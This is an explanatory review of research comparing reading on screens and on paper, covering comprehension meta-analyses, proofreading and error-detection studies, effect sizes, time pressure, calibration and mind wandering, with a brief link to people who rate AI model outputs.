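# Screen versus paper reading and the detection of errors in long documents

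## What is compared and how error detection is measured

Research on screen and paper reading compares how well people read the same text in print and on a display. Researchers call the surface the medium, which can be paper, a computer screen, a tablet, an e-reader or a phone. Most of this research concerns students reading to learn. A smaller and mostly older body of work concerns people finding errors in a text, often a long one, on a screen. Editors, examiners and programmers do this routinely, and many proofreading guides still tell people to print the document first.

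People who rate the outputs of AI models also check text for errors on screen. Their judgments help to train and evaluate the models, so an answer with an error they overlook can be counted as good. The work is hard even apart from any disadvantage of reading on screen. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating model answers relied on surface cues such as length, formality and the number of citations, and reported an overwhelming mental load.

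### Comprehension and error detection

In a comprehension study, people read a text without errors and then answer questions about it. Some questions test details that the text states, and others test inferences from it. Most of the studies pooled in *Don't throw away your printed books*, by Delgado, Vargas and colleagues, used both kinds. The "screen inferiority effect" is the finding that readers do slightly worse on these questions, on average, after reading on screen than after reading on paper.

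In a proofreading study, the experimenter plants errors in a text and counts how many of them the reader reports. Vitello (2022), in *What impacts success in proofreading?*, reviewed 26 experiments that compared proofreading on screen with proofreading on paper. The texts ranged from about 200 words to more than 1,500, and the frequency of errors ranged from one every 15 words to one every 170. In most of the later experiments, readers reported the errors aloud, and experimenters rarely asked anyone to correct them.

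Results for comprehension and error detection can differ, because a reader can understand a sentence without noticing an error in it. Someone who reads "the solar systim" knows what the writer meant and loses nothing on a comprehension test by missing the misspelling. In *Lexical Stress and Linguistic Predictability Influence Proofreading Behavior*, Harris and Perfetti (2016) gave students a 14-page printed biography of Al Gore with 40 misspellings, ten repeated words and ten missing words. They told one group that finding errors was the priority, and another that the study was about comprehension, with a note asking readers to circle any errors they noticed. Both groups answered about 88% of the comprehension questions correctly. But the group told to prioritize errors found 84% of the misspellings and 57% of the missing words, while the comprehension group found 71% and 34%.

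The comprehension test had only four simple questions, so it could have missed a modest difference in understanding. The measured gap in detection is, if anything, too small, because Harris and Perfetti excluded 14 readers in the comprehension group who circled nothing. In another group, told to do both tasks, two students answered every comprehension question correctly but found none of the misspellings. They had decided that the errors were there to distract them.

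Looking for spelling errors can also reduce comprehension. Strukelj and Niehorster (2018), in *One page of text*, tracked the eyes of 60 Swedish readers on single screen pages of 146 words. When asked to look for spelling errors, people read more slowly than usual but still scored about 0.7 points lower on a five-question comprehension test, roughly the same drop as when they skimmed. Strukelj and Niehorster also object to the word "proofreading", which can mean a search for misspellings, agreement errors, logical mistakes or even false facts.

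Reviews have not always separated the two outcomes. Delgado and colleagues point out that an earlier meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies, included proofreading among its reading tasks. An average that mixes the two is hard to use for either question.

### Detection rate and false alarms

The detection rate is the share of the errors in a text that a reader reports. A reader who marked every word would have a detection rate of 100%, but many of those marks would be false alarms, which are reports of an error where there is none. Suppose a text contains 20 errors and two readers each find 12 of them, a detection rate of 60%. The first reader marks nothing else, but the second also marks ten correct passages. Only 12 of the second reader's 22 marks (55%) then point to a real error, and somebody has to check all 22 to find out which.

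False alarms also help to explain a difference in detection rates. If people report fewer errors on screen than on paper and also raise fewer false alarms, they may have noticed just as much but become more reluctant to mark it, perhaps because marking is clumsier with a mouse. If they report fewer errors but raise as many false alarms or more, they are probably worse at telling errors from sound text. In Harris and Perfetti's experiments, the comprehension group averaged 1.7 false alarms and the group that hunted for errors averaged 2.3, so part of the drop in detection could be reluctance to mark errors.

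Readers differ widely on both measures. Individuals in that comprehension group found between 31% and 95% of the misspellings and raised between 0 and 14 false alarms. Søby, Ishkhanyan and Kristensen (2023), in *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*, asked Danish high school students to underline every error they noticed while reading for comprehension. Among the 211 students analysed, those who did better on a grammar quiz found more of the errors, as did those who said language errors annoyed them.

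Both measures depend on a key, a list of where the errors are. Researchers plant errors because nobody knows how many an ordinary document contains. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two human annotators marked errors in the same set of summaries. One marked 176 passages and the other 154. On a scale where 1 is full agreement, their agreement was 0.20 or 0.34, depending on the rule for counting a match. A detection rate for real model outputs would therefore depend on a key that careful people disagree about. Planting errors avoids this problem, but the text then contains more errors than most documents, and the reader usually knows they are there.

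### Surface and semantic errors

A surface error, such as a misspelling, is visible within a word or phrase. A semantic error shows only when the reader works out the meaning of a sentence, or of several passages together. The clearest comparison of the two is in *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults* (Shafto, 2015). Shafto gave 24 younger and 24 older adults passages of about 350 words on paper, with seven minutes for each. Every passage contained eight spelling errors ("graeter"), eight grammar errors (snow that "plaster itself" on a mountain) and eight errors of meaning. One error of meaning was the word "never" in a sentence about snow building up, which made the sentence deny the build-up while giving it as a reason the ice slides downhill.

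Readers found and corrected 76% of the spelling errors, 63% of the grammar errors and 39% of the meaning errors. They had trouble mainly with finding the errors. In some passages Shafto printed the errors in bold italics, so that readers only had to correct them, and success rose by 37 percentage points for meaning errors and 16 for spelling errors.

Shafto attributes the difference to attention. A skilled reader recognises words more or less automatically, and a wrong letter disrupts this. In a semantic error, every word is spelled correctly, so nothing looks odd until the reader relates the words to the rest of the sentence, or to something several paragraphs back. Grammar errors fall in between, because the reader can detect them within a phrase but has to compare at least two words.

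Two further results fit this account. In earlier experiments that Shafto cites, background noise did not affect the detection of spelling errors but made people worse at detecting errors that depend on context. In Shafto's own data, older adults detected spelling errors as well as younger adults did but were worse at detecting errors of grammar and meaning. Shafto did not measure attention directly, so the explanation remains an inference, though a reasonable one. Shafto also warns against treating error detection as evidence of comprehension, since older adults generally understand texts about as well as younger adults do.

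If reading on screen takes up attention or makes it shallower, it should first impair the detection of semantic errors. Almost all of the proofreading experiments in Vitello's review planted misspellings, alone or together with errors in grammar, punctuation or formatting, and very few used semantic errors. Language models seldom misspell words, so raters mostly face semantic errors, which these experiments rarely tested.

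### Effect sizes, prediction intervals and moderators

Studies use different tests, so a gap of two questions in one cannot be set directly against a gap of five points in another. Researchers therefore express the gap in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Hedges' g is the difference between two group means divided by their pooled standard deviation, with a correction for small samples:

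g = (mean on screen − mean on paper) / pooled standard deviation × (1 − 3/(4n − 9))

Here n is the total number of readers. Without the last factor, the measure is too high in small samples. *PERMUTOOLS*, a paper on a statistics package, puts the excess at up to about 4% for samples of fewer than 50 people. The factor is 0.96 with 20 readers and makes little difference with 200. The paper score is subtracted from the screen score, so a negative g favours paper.

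The meta-analysis by Delgado and colleagues found an average comprehension gap of g = −0.21, in favor of paper. If scores in both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, a randomly chosen person reading on paper will score higher than a randomly chosen person reading on a screen about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. The difference between their two scores is also normally distributed, with a mean of 0.21 standard deviations and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, so the probability that it is above zero is Φ(0.21/1.41) ≈ 0.56, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, the gap is about three points.

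For comparison, Harris and Perfetti's two groups differed by about 0.88 standard deviations in the number of misspellings they found, or 73% on the same conversion. What people think they are reading for can have a much larger effect than 0.21 standard deviations.

Small effects are also easy to miss. Most of the proofreading experiments in Vitello's review had about 20 readers in each condition. Two separate groups of that size have to differ by about 0.64 standard deviations to reach conventional significance, so such an experiment would usually miss a true effect of 0.21. Designs in which the same people read on both media can detect smaller effects, because each reader serves as their own comparison. These designs need a somewhat different measure of effect size, and Lakens (2013) explains the variants in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*.

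An average over many studies can hide a lot of variation, and the prediction interval describes that variation. Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, explain it as the range in which the true effect should fall in 95% of studies comparable to those in the pool. People often confuse it with the confidence interval, which describes only how precisely the researchers have estimated the average. The formula is

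average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

where τ² is the variance of the true effects between studies, SE is the standard error of the average, and t is a multiplier close to 2 when there are many studies. Adding studies shrinks SE and with it the confidence interval. It does nothing to τ, which reflects real differences between one study's conditions and another's.

The comprehension gap of −0.21 has a confidence interval of −0.28 to −0.14 and a prediction interval of −0.56 to 0.14. The average effect therefore almost certainly favours paper, but the true effect in a new study could be more than twice as large or could favour the screen. The two intervals imply a τ of about 0.17, nearly as large as the average effect. Siemens and colleagues recommend reporting the expected share of comparable studies beyond some threshold, and with a threshold of zero their method estimates that about 12% would favour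 the screen. These figures are rough, since Siemens and colleagues warn that τ² can be imprecise when data are limited, and *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis* advises caution even where prediction intervals reach their nominal coverage on average.

A moderator is a condition that changes the size of an effect. If people did equally well on both media with unlimited time, but worse on screen with a time limit, the time limit would be a moderator. An experimenter can test whether it is one by having some people read on each medium with the limit and others without it. A meta-analyst can instead compare studies that had a time limit with studies that did not, but this is weaker evidence because the two sets of studies will also differ in other ways.

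### What changes with the medium

Moving a text from paper to a screen changes several things at once, and any of them could explain a difference in results. Image quality depends on the display. Posture differs because readers can tilt a sheet or bring it closer, which they often cannot do with a monitor. Long texts need scrolling, and annotating them requires a mouse, keyboard or stylus. Messages and other windows on the device may distract the reader. People also bring reading habits to a screen, which several researchers cited by Delgado and colleagues believe are quicker and shallower than those they bring to paper.

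Several experiments in Vitello's review held some differences between screen and paper constant by fixing the paper on a stand at the angle of the screen, or by having readers call out errors in both media instead of marking them. This tests the display more cleanly, but it takes away the pen and the movable sheet, which may be part of why people print their documents.

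## The meta-analyses of comprehension on screen and paper

The average comprehension gap of −0.21 comes from 54 studies from 2000 to 2017. Delgado and colleagues searched databases, followed up citations and asked researchers for unpublished work. They kept a study if people read silently and on their own, in the language they use every day, and then took a comprehension test. The text also had to match in content, structure and images on screen and paper. This ruled out hyperlinks and web navigation, so the results concern plain text on a display, like a PDF of a printed article.

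Each person read on only one medium in 38 of the studies and on both in the other 16. Delgado and colleagues analysed the two designs separately and found an effect of −0.21 for each. The estimate for the studies in which people read on both media is less certain, with a confidence interval of −0.37 to −0.06 and a prediction interval of −0.90 to 0.47.

The studies had 171,055 participants between them, which sounds like more evidence than it is. Four large studies, most of them checks on whether a standardised test gives the same scores on both media, supplied 165,778 of these people. The other 50 studies had about 105 people each on average. Still, the four did not dominate the result, because the analysis used a random-effects model. Such a model assumes that the true effect differs from study to study, and it gives each comparison a weight of

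1 / (τ² + v)

where τ² is the variance of the true effects and v is the sampling variance of that comparison. With two groups of 40 people, v is about 1/40 + 1/40 = 0.05. With tens of thousands of people it is close to zero. Since τ here is about 0.17, τ² is about 0.03, and the huge comparison gets only about 2.7 times the weight of the small one. Leaving out all four large studies moved the average from −0.21 to −0.22.

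### Conditions that change the size of the gap

Delgado and colleagues sorted the comparisons by how the researchers had run them, to find out where the gap is larger. They included only studies in which each person read on one medium, because there were too few in which each person read on both.

| Condition | Category | Comparisons | Average g (95% confidence interval) | Significant difference? |
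|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time | Limited | 27 | −0.26 (−0.35 to −0.16) | Yes |
| | Self-paced | 20 | −0.09 (−0.22 to 0.05) | |
| Genre | Informational | 34 | −0.27 (−0.36 to −0.18) | Yes |
| | Mixed | 10 | −0.30 (−0.40 to −0.21) | |
| | Narrative | 7 | 0.01 (−0.20 to 0.20) | |
| Scrolling | Needed | 37 | −0.25 (−0.33 to −0.16) | No |
| | Not needed | 12 | −0.13 (−0.27 to 0.01) | |
| Device | Computer | 42 | −0.23 (−0.31 to −0.15) | No |
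| | Handheld | 14 | −0.12 (−0.27 to 0.03) | |
| Text length | Under 1,000 words | 22 | −0.25 (−0.34 to −0.16) | No |
| | 1,000 words or more | 26 | −0.22 (−0.33 to −0.11) | |
| Readers | Grades 1 to 6 | 8 | −0.19 (−0.35 to −0.03) | No |
| | Grades 7 to 12 | 8 | −0.15 (−0.29 to −0.02) | |
| | Undergraduates | 36 | −0.28 (−0.38 to −0.18) | |
| Text available during the test | No | 33 | −0.26 (−0.37 to −0.16) | No |
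| | Yes | 16 | −0.18 (−0.29 to −0.07) | |
| Year of publication | 2000 to 2017 | 56 | gap grows by about 0.01 a year | Yes |

Three of the 14 tests found a statistically significant difference: those for time limits, genre and year of publication. Their p-values were about 0.03 to 0.04 and were not corrected for multiple testing. Chance alone would produce 0.7 significant results in 14 tests on average, so each of the three findings needs support from other evidence. The next section covers experiments that varied time limits directly.

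Every row of the table compares different sets of studies and is therefore open to confounding, especially since the conditions tend to occur together. Rakefet Ackerman, one of the four people who carried out the meta-analysis, had earlier run several of its experiments with other colleagues. In five of the comparisons from those experiments, undergraduates read long informational texts on a computer, with scrolling, and three of the five had a time limit. If the gap is larger in such studies, the table cannot show which of these features is responsible.

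The factors in the rows without a significant difference may still matter. The gap is 0.12 larger in studies that needed scrolling, but the margin of error on that difference is about 0.16 either way, so scrolling might make no difference or might more than double the gap. The averages for length are close, but they provide little evidence about long documents, because many of the "long" texts in this literature have 1,000 to 1,200 words, which is two or three printed pages.

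### Agreement between the syntheses

Other researchers have pooled the same literature and reached similar averages. Kong, Seo and Zhai (2018), in *Comparison of reading performance on screen and on paper*, combined 17 studies from 2000 to 2016 and also got −0.21. Theirs is the meta-analysis that counted proofreading as a reading task, and it included people reading in a second language. None of the moderators they tested was significant. Clinton (2019), in *Reading from paper compared to screens*, used stricter criteria, accepting only supervised experiments that assigned people to a medium at random or balanced the texts across media. The 33 that qualified, with 2,799 participants, gave an average of −0.25.

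This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the syntheses largely pool the same experiments. About two thirds of the 29 reports that Clinton used are also among those that Delgado and colleagues pooled. The close match shows that the average holds under different inclusion rules and different analysts, but it is much weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be.

### Informational and narrative texts

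The genre difference has the most support from other syntheses. Clinton found a gap of −0.32 for expository (informational) texts and −0.04 for narrative ones, though only seven studies used narratives. In *No Negative Effects of Reading on Screen on Comprehension of Narrative Texts*, Schwabe, Lind and colleagues (2022) then gathered studies of narrative reading, with 2,239 readers in total, and found no harm to comprehension from reading on a screen.

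Delgado and colleagues attribute the difference to the greater effort that informational texts require. These texts have more specialised vocabulary and more complex structure than stories, and readers can rely less on everyday knowledge to follow them. If people bring quicker and shallower reading habits to a screen, as the shallowing hypothesis proposes, their comprehension should suffer more when the text is demanding.

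Few studies have tested genre directly. Among those that Delgado and colleagues pooled, a conference poster on Argentine high school students varied both genre and medium, and found an advantage for paper only with informational texts. Two others found no such pattern. Still, two larger syntheses found a difference in the same direction, so it is probably real, at least on computers. Most documents that people check for errors are informational, so −0.27 or −0.32 is a better guide than the overall average to how well people understand them on screen.

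### Handheld devices

Most of the early studies used computers. *Reading comprehension on handheld devices vs. on paper*, by Salmerón, Altamura and colleagues, covers only tablets and e-readers and includes 49 studies from 2010 onwards. Since 24 of these had not appeared in any earlier review, it is the closest thing to an independent check on the older results. The average gap was −0.11 when different people read on each medium and −0.10 when the same people read on both, about half the gap in the older syntheses.

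The smaller figure depends on the exclusion of two extreme results from the studies with separate groups. When Salmerón and colleagues put these back, the average shrank to −0.07 and was no longer significant. The prediction interval, −0.49 to 0.26, allows for quite large effects in either direction.

None of the three significant moderators from the 2018 analysis reappeared. The gap was −0.13 with a time limit and −0.11 without one. The order for genre reversed, with −0.21 for narratives and −0.08 for expository texts, although the difference was not significant. Salmerón and colleagues suggest that time pressure and difficult texts may matter less on a device that people hold like a book. The earlier moderators may also have been partly due to chance.

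The gap did vary with the readers' age and the setting. Undergraduates had a gap of −0.23, while school pupils did slightly better on screen (0.06). People who did the task individually also had a gap of −0.23, and people in group sessions had none. These differences may reflect a single effect, since researchers usually test pupils in classrooms and undergraduates in laboratories, and there were too few studies to separate age from setting. The pupils' advantage on screen is doubtful in any case, because the only two comparisons with large representative samples, of fourth and eighth graders, both favoured paper. The undergraduates' gap of −0.23 is close to the −0.28 for undergraduates in the older, mostly computer-based studies. The smaller average for handheld devices therefore does not mean that a tablet would remove most of the gap for an adult reader.

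In the studies where the same people read on both media, the results varied less than chance alone would predict. Cochran's Q, a measure of how much results vary between studies, was 7.3, where chance would give about 20. Salmerón and colleagues take the low variation as a sign of a consistent effect, but it may reflect an assumption in their analysis. Analysing such studies requires the correlation between a person's scores on the two media, which no study reported. Salmerón and colleagues assumed 0.10, whereas Delgado and colleagues had assumed 0.70. A low value makes each study's result look less precise than it probably was, which can hide real differences between studies.

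### Whether the gap is growing

Delgado and colleagues found that the gap in comprehension between screen and paper grew by 0.01 a year. That adds up to 0.17 over the 17 years they covered, nearly as much as the average gap itself, though because the yearly figure is rounded to two decimals, the total could be anything from about 0.09 to 0.26. If people did worse on screen because they lacked practice, the gap should have shrunk as each generation grew up with more devices.

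They read this as a warning that experience with technology will not solve the problem and may make it worse. But the year of publication is a rough proxy for a generation of readers. Research methods also changed over those years, as Delgado and colleagues acknowledge, and so did the displays.

The other syntheses do not support the trend. Kong and colleagues thought the gap was shrinking after 2013, though not significantly. Salmerón and colleagues found no trend on handheld devices between 2010 and 2022, but their confidence interval for the yearly change (−0.031 to 0.036) includes both growth and decline of 0.01 a year. It seems safe to say that the gap has not disappeared, but it is unknown whether it is growing.

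In *Decoding digital reading*, Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger (2026) synthesised 56 studies, and paper again ranked above every kind of device. In *Effects of Medium, Text Structure and Participant Characteristics on Reading Comprehension*, Tüchler and Cain (2026) reported a preregistered experiment with 120 German pupils aged 9 to 12. Each child read two expository texts, either on two printed pages or by scrolling on a computer, and then answered six multiple-choice questions on each without going back to the text. The children who read on screen scored lower, even after Tüchler and Cain allowed for differences in vocabulary and word recognition. This gap appeared even though there was no time limit.

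### Students and skilled readers

Almost everyone in these studies was a student. In the analysis by Delgado and colleagues, 64% of the comparisons between separate groups involved undergraduates, and only three comparisons involved graduates or professionals, too few to analyse. Nearly all the adults in the experiments Clinton pooled were also at college.

The closest evidence on skilled adults comes from medicine and related fields. *A meta-analysis of the effect of paper versus digital reading* (Fontaine and colleagues, 2021) pooled ten studies of 817 health students, trainees and residents (doctors in specialist training). The overall gap was −0.08, with a confidence interval of −0.28 to 0.12, so there may be no effect. For texts from the readers' own field, the gap was −0.36, with an interval of −0.69 to −0.03.

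The larger effect in professionals would fit the genre results, since professional texts are dense and informational. It could also be noise in a small subgroup, because the two intervals overlap a good deal and Fontaine and colleagues rate the quality of the evidence as low. Although background knowledge should make a text easier, these results give no strong reason to think that expertise protects readers from the effect. They also don't provide a good estimate of its size in professionals.

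### How solid the average is

The studies' results vary much more than chance would explain. About 72% of the variance in the results that Delgado and colleagues pooled reflects real differences between studies rather than sampling error, and Clinton reports 70%. National school assessments also conflict. *Digital versus Paper Reading*, a systematic review, cites South African data from 2016 that showed no difference between the media and German data from 2012 that showed lower scores for digital reading, although such assessments do not always use the same texts on screen and paper. The moderators account for only part of the variation. Delgado and colleagues suspect that test quality and readers' social background, which few studies reported, account for some of the rest.

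Publication bias is a smaller worry. Researchers might not publish null results, which would inflate the average. Delgado and colleagues calculated that it would take 1,727 unpublished null results to cancel the effect, but this assumes that the missing studies average exactly zero, and it does not show how far a moderate bias would shrink the gap. Their comparison of published and unpublished studies is more informative. The averages were −0.22 and −0.19, a difference too small to suggest that null results were being withheld. Egger's test, which checks whether small studies have unusually large effects, was not significant for their data or for the syntheses by Clinton and by Salmerón and colleagues, although the handheld studies looked somewhat lopsided when plotted.

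Unreliable comprehension tests may make the gap look too small, because random error widens the spread of scores and so shrinks the standardised difference (g). The observed g is roughly the true g multiplied by the square root of the test's reliability. With a reliability of 0.70, a true gap of 0.25 would appear as about 0.21. For many of the experiments on Clinton's list, the researchers did not report how reliable their test was.

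### Whether a gap this small matters

An effect of −0.21 is small by the usual conventions, but Delgado and colleagues point out that effects in reading research are rarely large. Comprehension grows by about 0.32 standard deviations a year in elementary school, so the gap equals about two thirds of a year's growth. It is also about half the effect of remedial reading programmes.

Comparing the gap between screen and paper with yearly growth is of limited help because growth falls from 0.55 in first grade to 0.08 in sixth. The same gap therefore equals about 40% of a year's growth for first graders and more than two and a half years' growth for sixth graders. The comparison doesn't apply to adults, who no longer make these yearly gains.

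How much the difference between screen and paper matters depends on what the scores are used for. One person reading one report would not notice it. But suppose half of the people reading on paper pass an exam. If the people reading on screen score 0.21 standard deviations lower and the scores are normally distributed, only about 42% of them will pass. This is why Delgado and colleagues worry most about admission tests that some candidates take on paper and others on a computer.

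### Comprehension scores and finding errors

Almost none of these studies planted errors for readers to find, so no detection rate can be worked out from their results.

In the meta-analyses, reading on screen did not lower scores more on questions that require an inference than on questions about stated details. That difference would be expected if shallower reading on screen mainly impaired the detection of semantic errors. Clinton found a gap of −0.33 on literal questions and −0.26 on inferential ones, and in the analysis by Delgado and colleagues the type of question made no significant difference. Clinton also describes three experiments in which students grasped the main idea equally well on both media but remembered fewer details from the screen.

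Poor memory for details would matter to someone checking whether page 30 contradicts page 4, but it should matter much less for an error within a single sentence, which is still in front of the reader. The gap doesn't seem to come from people rushing on screen, since Clinton found no reliable difference in reading time across 14 studies.

The comparisons most like checking a document are the 16 in which people could return to the text while answering. The gap in these was −0.18, somewhat smaller than in the others but still clearly in favour of paper. Readers can work out from a comprehension question what to look for, but someone checking a document for errors has no such help.

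## Reading under time pressure

The comprehension gap is larger in studies with a time limit, but this could be due to other differences between those studies and the rest. Ackerman and colleagues tested time limits more directly by giving people the same texts on screen and on paper under different time conditions. They also asked people to predict their own test scores, to measure calibration, which is how closely predicted scores match actual ones. Someone who predicts 75% and scores 65% is overconfident by ten points.

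### Fixed time and free time

Ackerman and Goldsmith (2011), in *Metacognitive Regulation of Text Learning*, gave 70 social science and humanities students six informational texts of 1,000 to 1,200 words. Half read them in Microsoft Word and half read printouts with the same layout. Both groups could highlight and make notes, and had seven minutes for each text. They then predicted their score and took a test of ten multiple-choice questions, five on details and five on deeper understanding. In a second experiment, 74 other students read the same texts at their own pace, within a loose limit of 90 minutes for all six texts and tests.

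| | Seven minutes, screen | Seven minutes, paper | Free time, screen | Free time, paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted score | 71.0% | 65.6% | 73.6% | 74.6% |
| Actual score | 61.0% | 60.7% | 63.2% | 72.3% |
| Overconfidence (points) | 10.1 | 5.0 | 10.4 | 2.3 |
| Average reading time per text (minutes) | 7 | 7 | 9.1 | 10.0 |

Students reading on paper and on screen scored the same when they had seven minutes per text. When they could set their own pace, the paper readers scored nine points higher, a gap of 0.79 standard deviations, which is nearly four times the average in the meta-analyses. The pooled studies suggest that time limits have the opposite effect.

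The equal scores after seven minutes count against explanations based on the display. If glare or scrolling made a text harder to take in, people should have learned less from the screen in the same time. Clumsy annotation tools don't explain the gap when reading time was unlimited either, because the students reading on screen marked more of their texts (4.7 of the six, against 3.5 on paper).

Ackerman and Goldsmith describe the greater overconfidence on screen as significant in both experiments, but the statistic they give for the seven-minute experiment, F(1, 68) = 2.50, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.12. The evidence is much stronger in the free-time experiment, where the two groups predicted similar scores but the screen group scored lower.

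### Engineering students under a time limit

Most students in that population strongly preferred paper, so they might have done worse on screen simply because they disliked it. Ackerman and Lauterman (2012), in *Taking reading comprehension exams on screen or on paper?*, therefore tested engineering students, who were used to reading on screen and preferred paper only moderately. They used the same texts as the earlier study, again with predictions and multiple-choice tests. Some students had seven minutes per text and others had as long as they wanted.

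Without a time limit, students scored equally well on screen and on paper. With a limit, those reading on screen scored lower and were more overconfident than those reading on paper. The students reading on paper responded to the limit by learning more per minute, but those reading on screen did not.

In a second experiment, each student read under three conditions: with free time, with a limit announced in advance, and with a surprise interruption after the same number of minutes. When the interruption was a surprise, students did equally well on paper and on screen. When they knew about the limit, those who read on paper and preferred it did better than when they were interrupted, while those who read on screen did no better. Reading time was the same in both time-limited conditions, so the difference must come from how students used that time.

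The two studies conflict, however. The texts and the seven-minute limit were the same, and the students in the 2011 study also knew about the limit beforehand, yet their scores on the two media were equal. Perhaps the humanities students managed their reading poorly on screen even with plenty of time, while the engineers did so only when time was short. That would explain the untimed results, but not why the humanities students on paper failed to benefit from knowing the limit. No single experiment has compared the two kinds of students, so the reason for the reversal is unknown.

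### How readers decide when to stop

Ackerman and Goldsmith explain their results with a standard model of how people study. A reader starts with a rough target, such as knowing a text well enough to score 70% on a test. While reading, they keep estimating how well they would do, and they stop when the estimate reaches the target. If the estimate is ten points too high, they stop when they would score only about 60%.

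To test this, the experimenters asked half of the students in the free-time experiment to predict their score every three minutes. From the predictions just before and just after each student stopped, they estimated that both groups were aiming for about the same score, 68.5% on screen and 69.5% on paper. But after the first three minutes, the students reading on screen already expected to score 48%, compared with 36% for those reading on paper, although the seven-minute experiment found no evidence that people learn faster from a screen.

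On screen, students' decisions to stop were also less closely tied to their predictions. Students reading on paper stopped at their highest prediction for 98% of the texts, consistent with the model's assumption, compared with 79% for those reading on screen. The screen readers varied widely. Ten of the 18 always stopped at their highest prediction, and at least one never did.

Stopping too soon probably explains less than half of the nine-point gap. Students who read on paper and chose their own reading time read for three minutes longer than those in the seven-minute experiment and scored 11.6 points higher, or nearly four points a minute. On screen, students read for 2.1 minutes longer and scored only 2.2 points higher, or about one point a minute. If the students on screen had read for another 0.9 minutes, as long as those on paper, and gained four points a minute, they would have closed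 about 3.5 points of the gap. The rest would have to come from students on screen using their time less well. This calculation is rough because it compares different groups of students and the difference in reading time was not significant.

People reading under a time limit still choose which paragraphs to reread and which to skim. Someone who wrongly believes they have understood a passage will spend their time on other passages instead. This fits the engineering students' results, which showed a gap between screen and paper only when the students knew the limit and could plan for it.

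### Whether calibration is really worse on screen

In the experiments Clinton pooled, people judged their own performance more accurately on paper than on screen, by about 0.20 standard deviations. The gap in comprehension was about as large, and the two differences may be related.

Overconfidence is the predicted score minus the actual score, so if predictions stay the same and scores fall, overconfidence rises. In an experiment in *Overcoming Screen Inferiority in Text Learning* (Lauterman and Ackerman, 2013), scores changed with the medium and the task while predictions stayed almost constant, so nearly all the differences in overconfidence came from the scores. In such data, greater overconfidence on screen could be a result of poorer learning rather than its cause.

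The same difficulty affects *Too fast, too confident* (2026), a study of 141 seventh and eighth graders who each read one science text in print and another on screen. On screen, they read faster, were more overconfident and understood less. A statistical analysis linked shorter reading times to greater overconfidence, which was in turn linked to lower comprehension. The link between reading time and overconfidence is informative, but the link between overconfidence and comprehension is hard to interpret if the overconfidence score was calculated in the usual way, because that calculation includes the comprehension score.

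Ackerman and Goldsmith also tested whether students could tell which of the six texts they had learned best. Students could hardly do so on screen or on paper, with average correlations of 0.03 to 0.21 between their predictions and scores. The scores may have varied too little from text to text for a fair test. Still, if students judge their learning this poorly on paper too, it is harder to attribute paper's advantage to good judgment.

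### The shallowing hypothesis

A broader explanation, the shallowing hypothesis, is that people read superficially on screen out of habit, even when the text is long and difficult. Salmerón, Altamura and colleagues (2025) describe this habit as a mindset that develops through long practice with digital devices and favours quick, short reading with immediate gratification. The habit could also cause overconfidence, since superficial readers may not notice what they have failed to understand.

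The best evidence that the reader's mindset contributes to worse performance on screen comes from tasks with almost no reading. With long texts, it is hard to separate mindset from the practical difficulties of a screen, such as scrolling. Sidi, Shpigelman and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding metacognitive inferiority on screen by exposing cues for depth of processing*, therefore used short but difficult problems. In their first experiment, people did worse on screen only under time pressure, as the engineering students had with long texts. In the second, which had little time pressure, people did worse on screen on problems that the experimenters presented as a preliminary to the main task, but equally well on the main problems. In the third, each problem was only three words long, and people were again more overconfident on screen under time pressure.

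Navigation and eye strain can hardly explain a screen disadvantage on tasks only three words long. Sidi and colleagues conclude that people process information less deeply on screen when a feature of the task, such as a short time limit or an unimportant purpose, suggests that shallow processing is acceptable. People may well see a routine document check as unimportant, but participants in these experiments were not looking for errors.

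Evidence is mixed on whether people read faster on screen, as they might if they were reading shallowly. The adolescents in *Too fast, too confident* did read faster, but in Clinton's meta-analysis the difference in reading time was only 0.08 standard deviations and not reliable. People could also read superficially at a normal speed if their attention was elsewhere.

### Mind wandering

Delgado and Salmerón (2020), in *The inattentive on-screen reading*, measured attention directly by having an experimenter interrupt readers about every 99 seconds to ask whether their mind had been wandering. The readers were 140 Spanish undergraduates, and the text was a popular science article of 3,010 words, about three times as long as most texts in this research. Some read it in the printed magazine and others as a PDF on a desktop computer. Half of the students had no time limit and half had 16.5 minutes,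 75% of the average time readers needed in a pilot study.

With free time, students' minds wandered equally often on both media, and they understood the article equally well. Under time pressure, students reading in print had less mind wandering than those who read in print with free time, and their comprehension did not suffer. Students reading on screen did not reduce their mind wandering under time pressure, and they scored about 0.4 standard deviations lower in comprehension than print readers with the same time limit. This pattern matches the one among the engineering students, but with a much longer text.

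But the students in all four groups predicted their scores accurately, so a gap can arise without any difference in calibration. Delgado and Salmerón suggest that the repeated questions about mind wandering may have warned students how distracted they were. About half of those under time pressure did not finish the article, which should also have made them cautious. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out worse calibration on screen in ordinary reading.

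The evidence that mind wandering caused the gap is weak. The effect of the time limit on mind wandering differed between media, but the p-value was 0.047, just below the usual threshold. When Delgado and Salmerón adjusted for mind wandering, the corresponding p-value for comprehension rose from 0.03 to 0.07, a small change that leaves most of the effect unexplained.

The results also fit the shallowing hypothesis only in part. Without time pressure, students were no less attentive on screen than on paper, as they should have been if screens always triggered superficial reading. The number of hours a day they reported using digital devices was unrelated to both comprehension and mind wandering. This correlation does not test whether heavy users lose the most when reading on screen, as the hypothesis would predict. But there is little direct evidence so far that digital habits, rather than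 something else about screens, are responsible.

### Distraction from outside

Students in these experiments read in quiet rooms with nothing else to do on the computer. People reading on a screen at their desks also have messages and other windows to distract them. Delgado and Salmerón cite a study in which students reading a textbook at home multitasked more often if they had the electronic version.

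Shen (2025), in *Distractions in digital reading*, pooled 124 comparisons between people who read with and without a distraction. Distraction lowered comprehension by 0.64 standard deviations on average. The effect was similar with a time limit (−0.61) and without one (−0.70). It was also similar on paper (−0.61) and on a computer (−0.75), a difference well within the margin of error. These results show no sign that a given distraction harms comprehension more on screen than on paper. Screens could still harm comprehension by exposing readers to more distractions.

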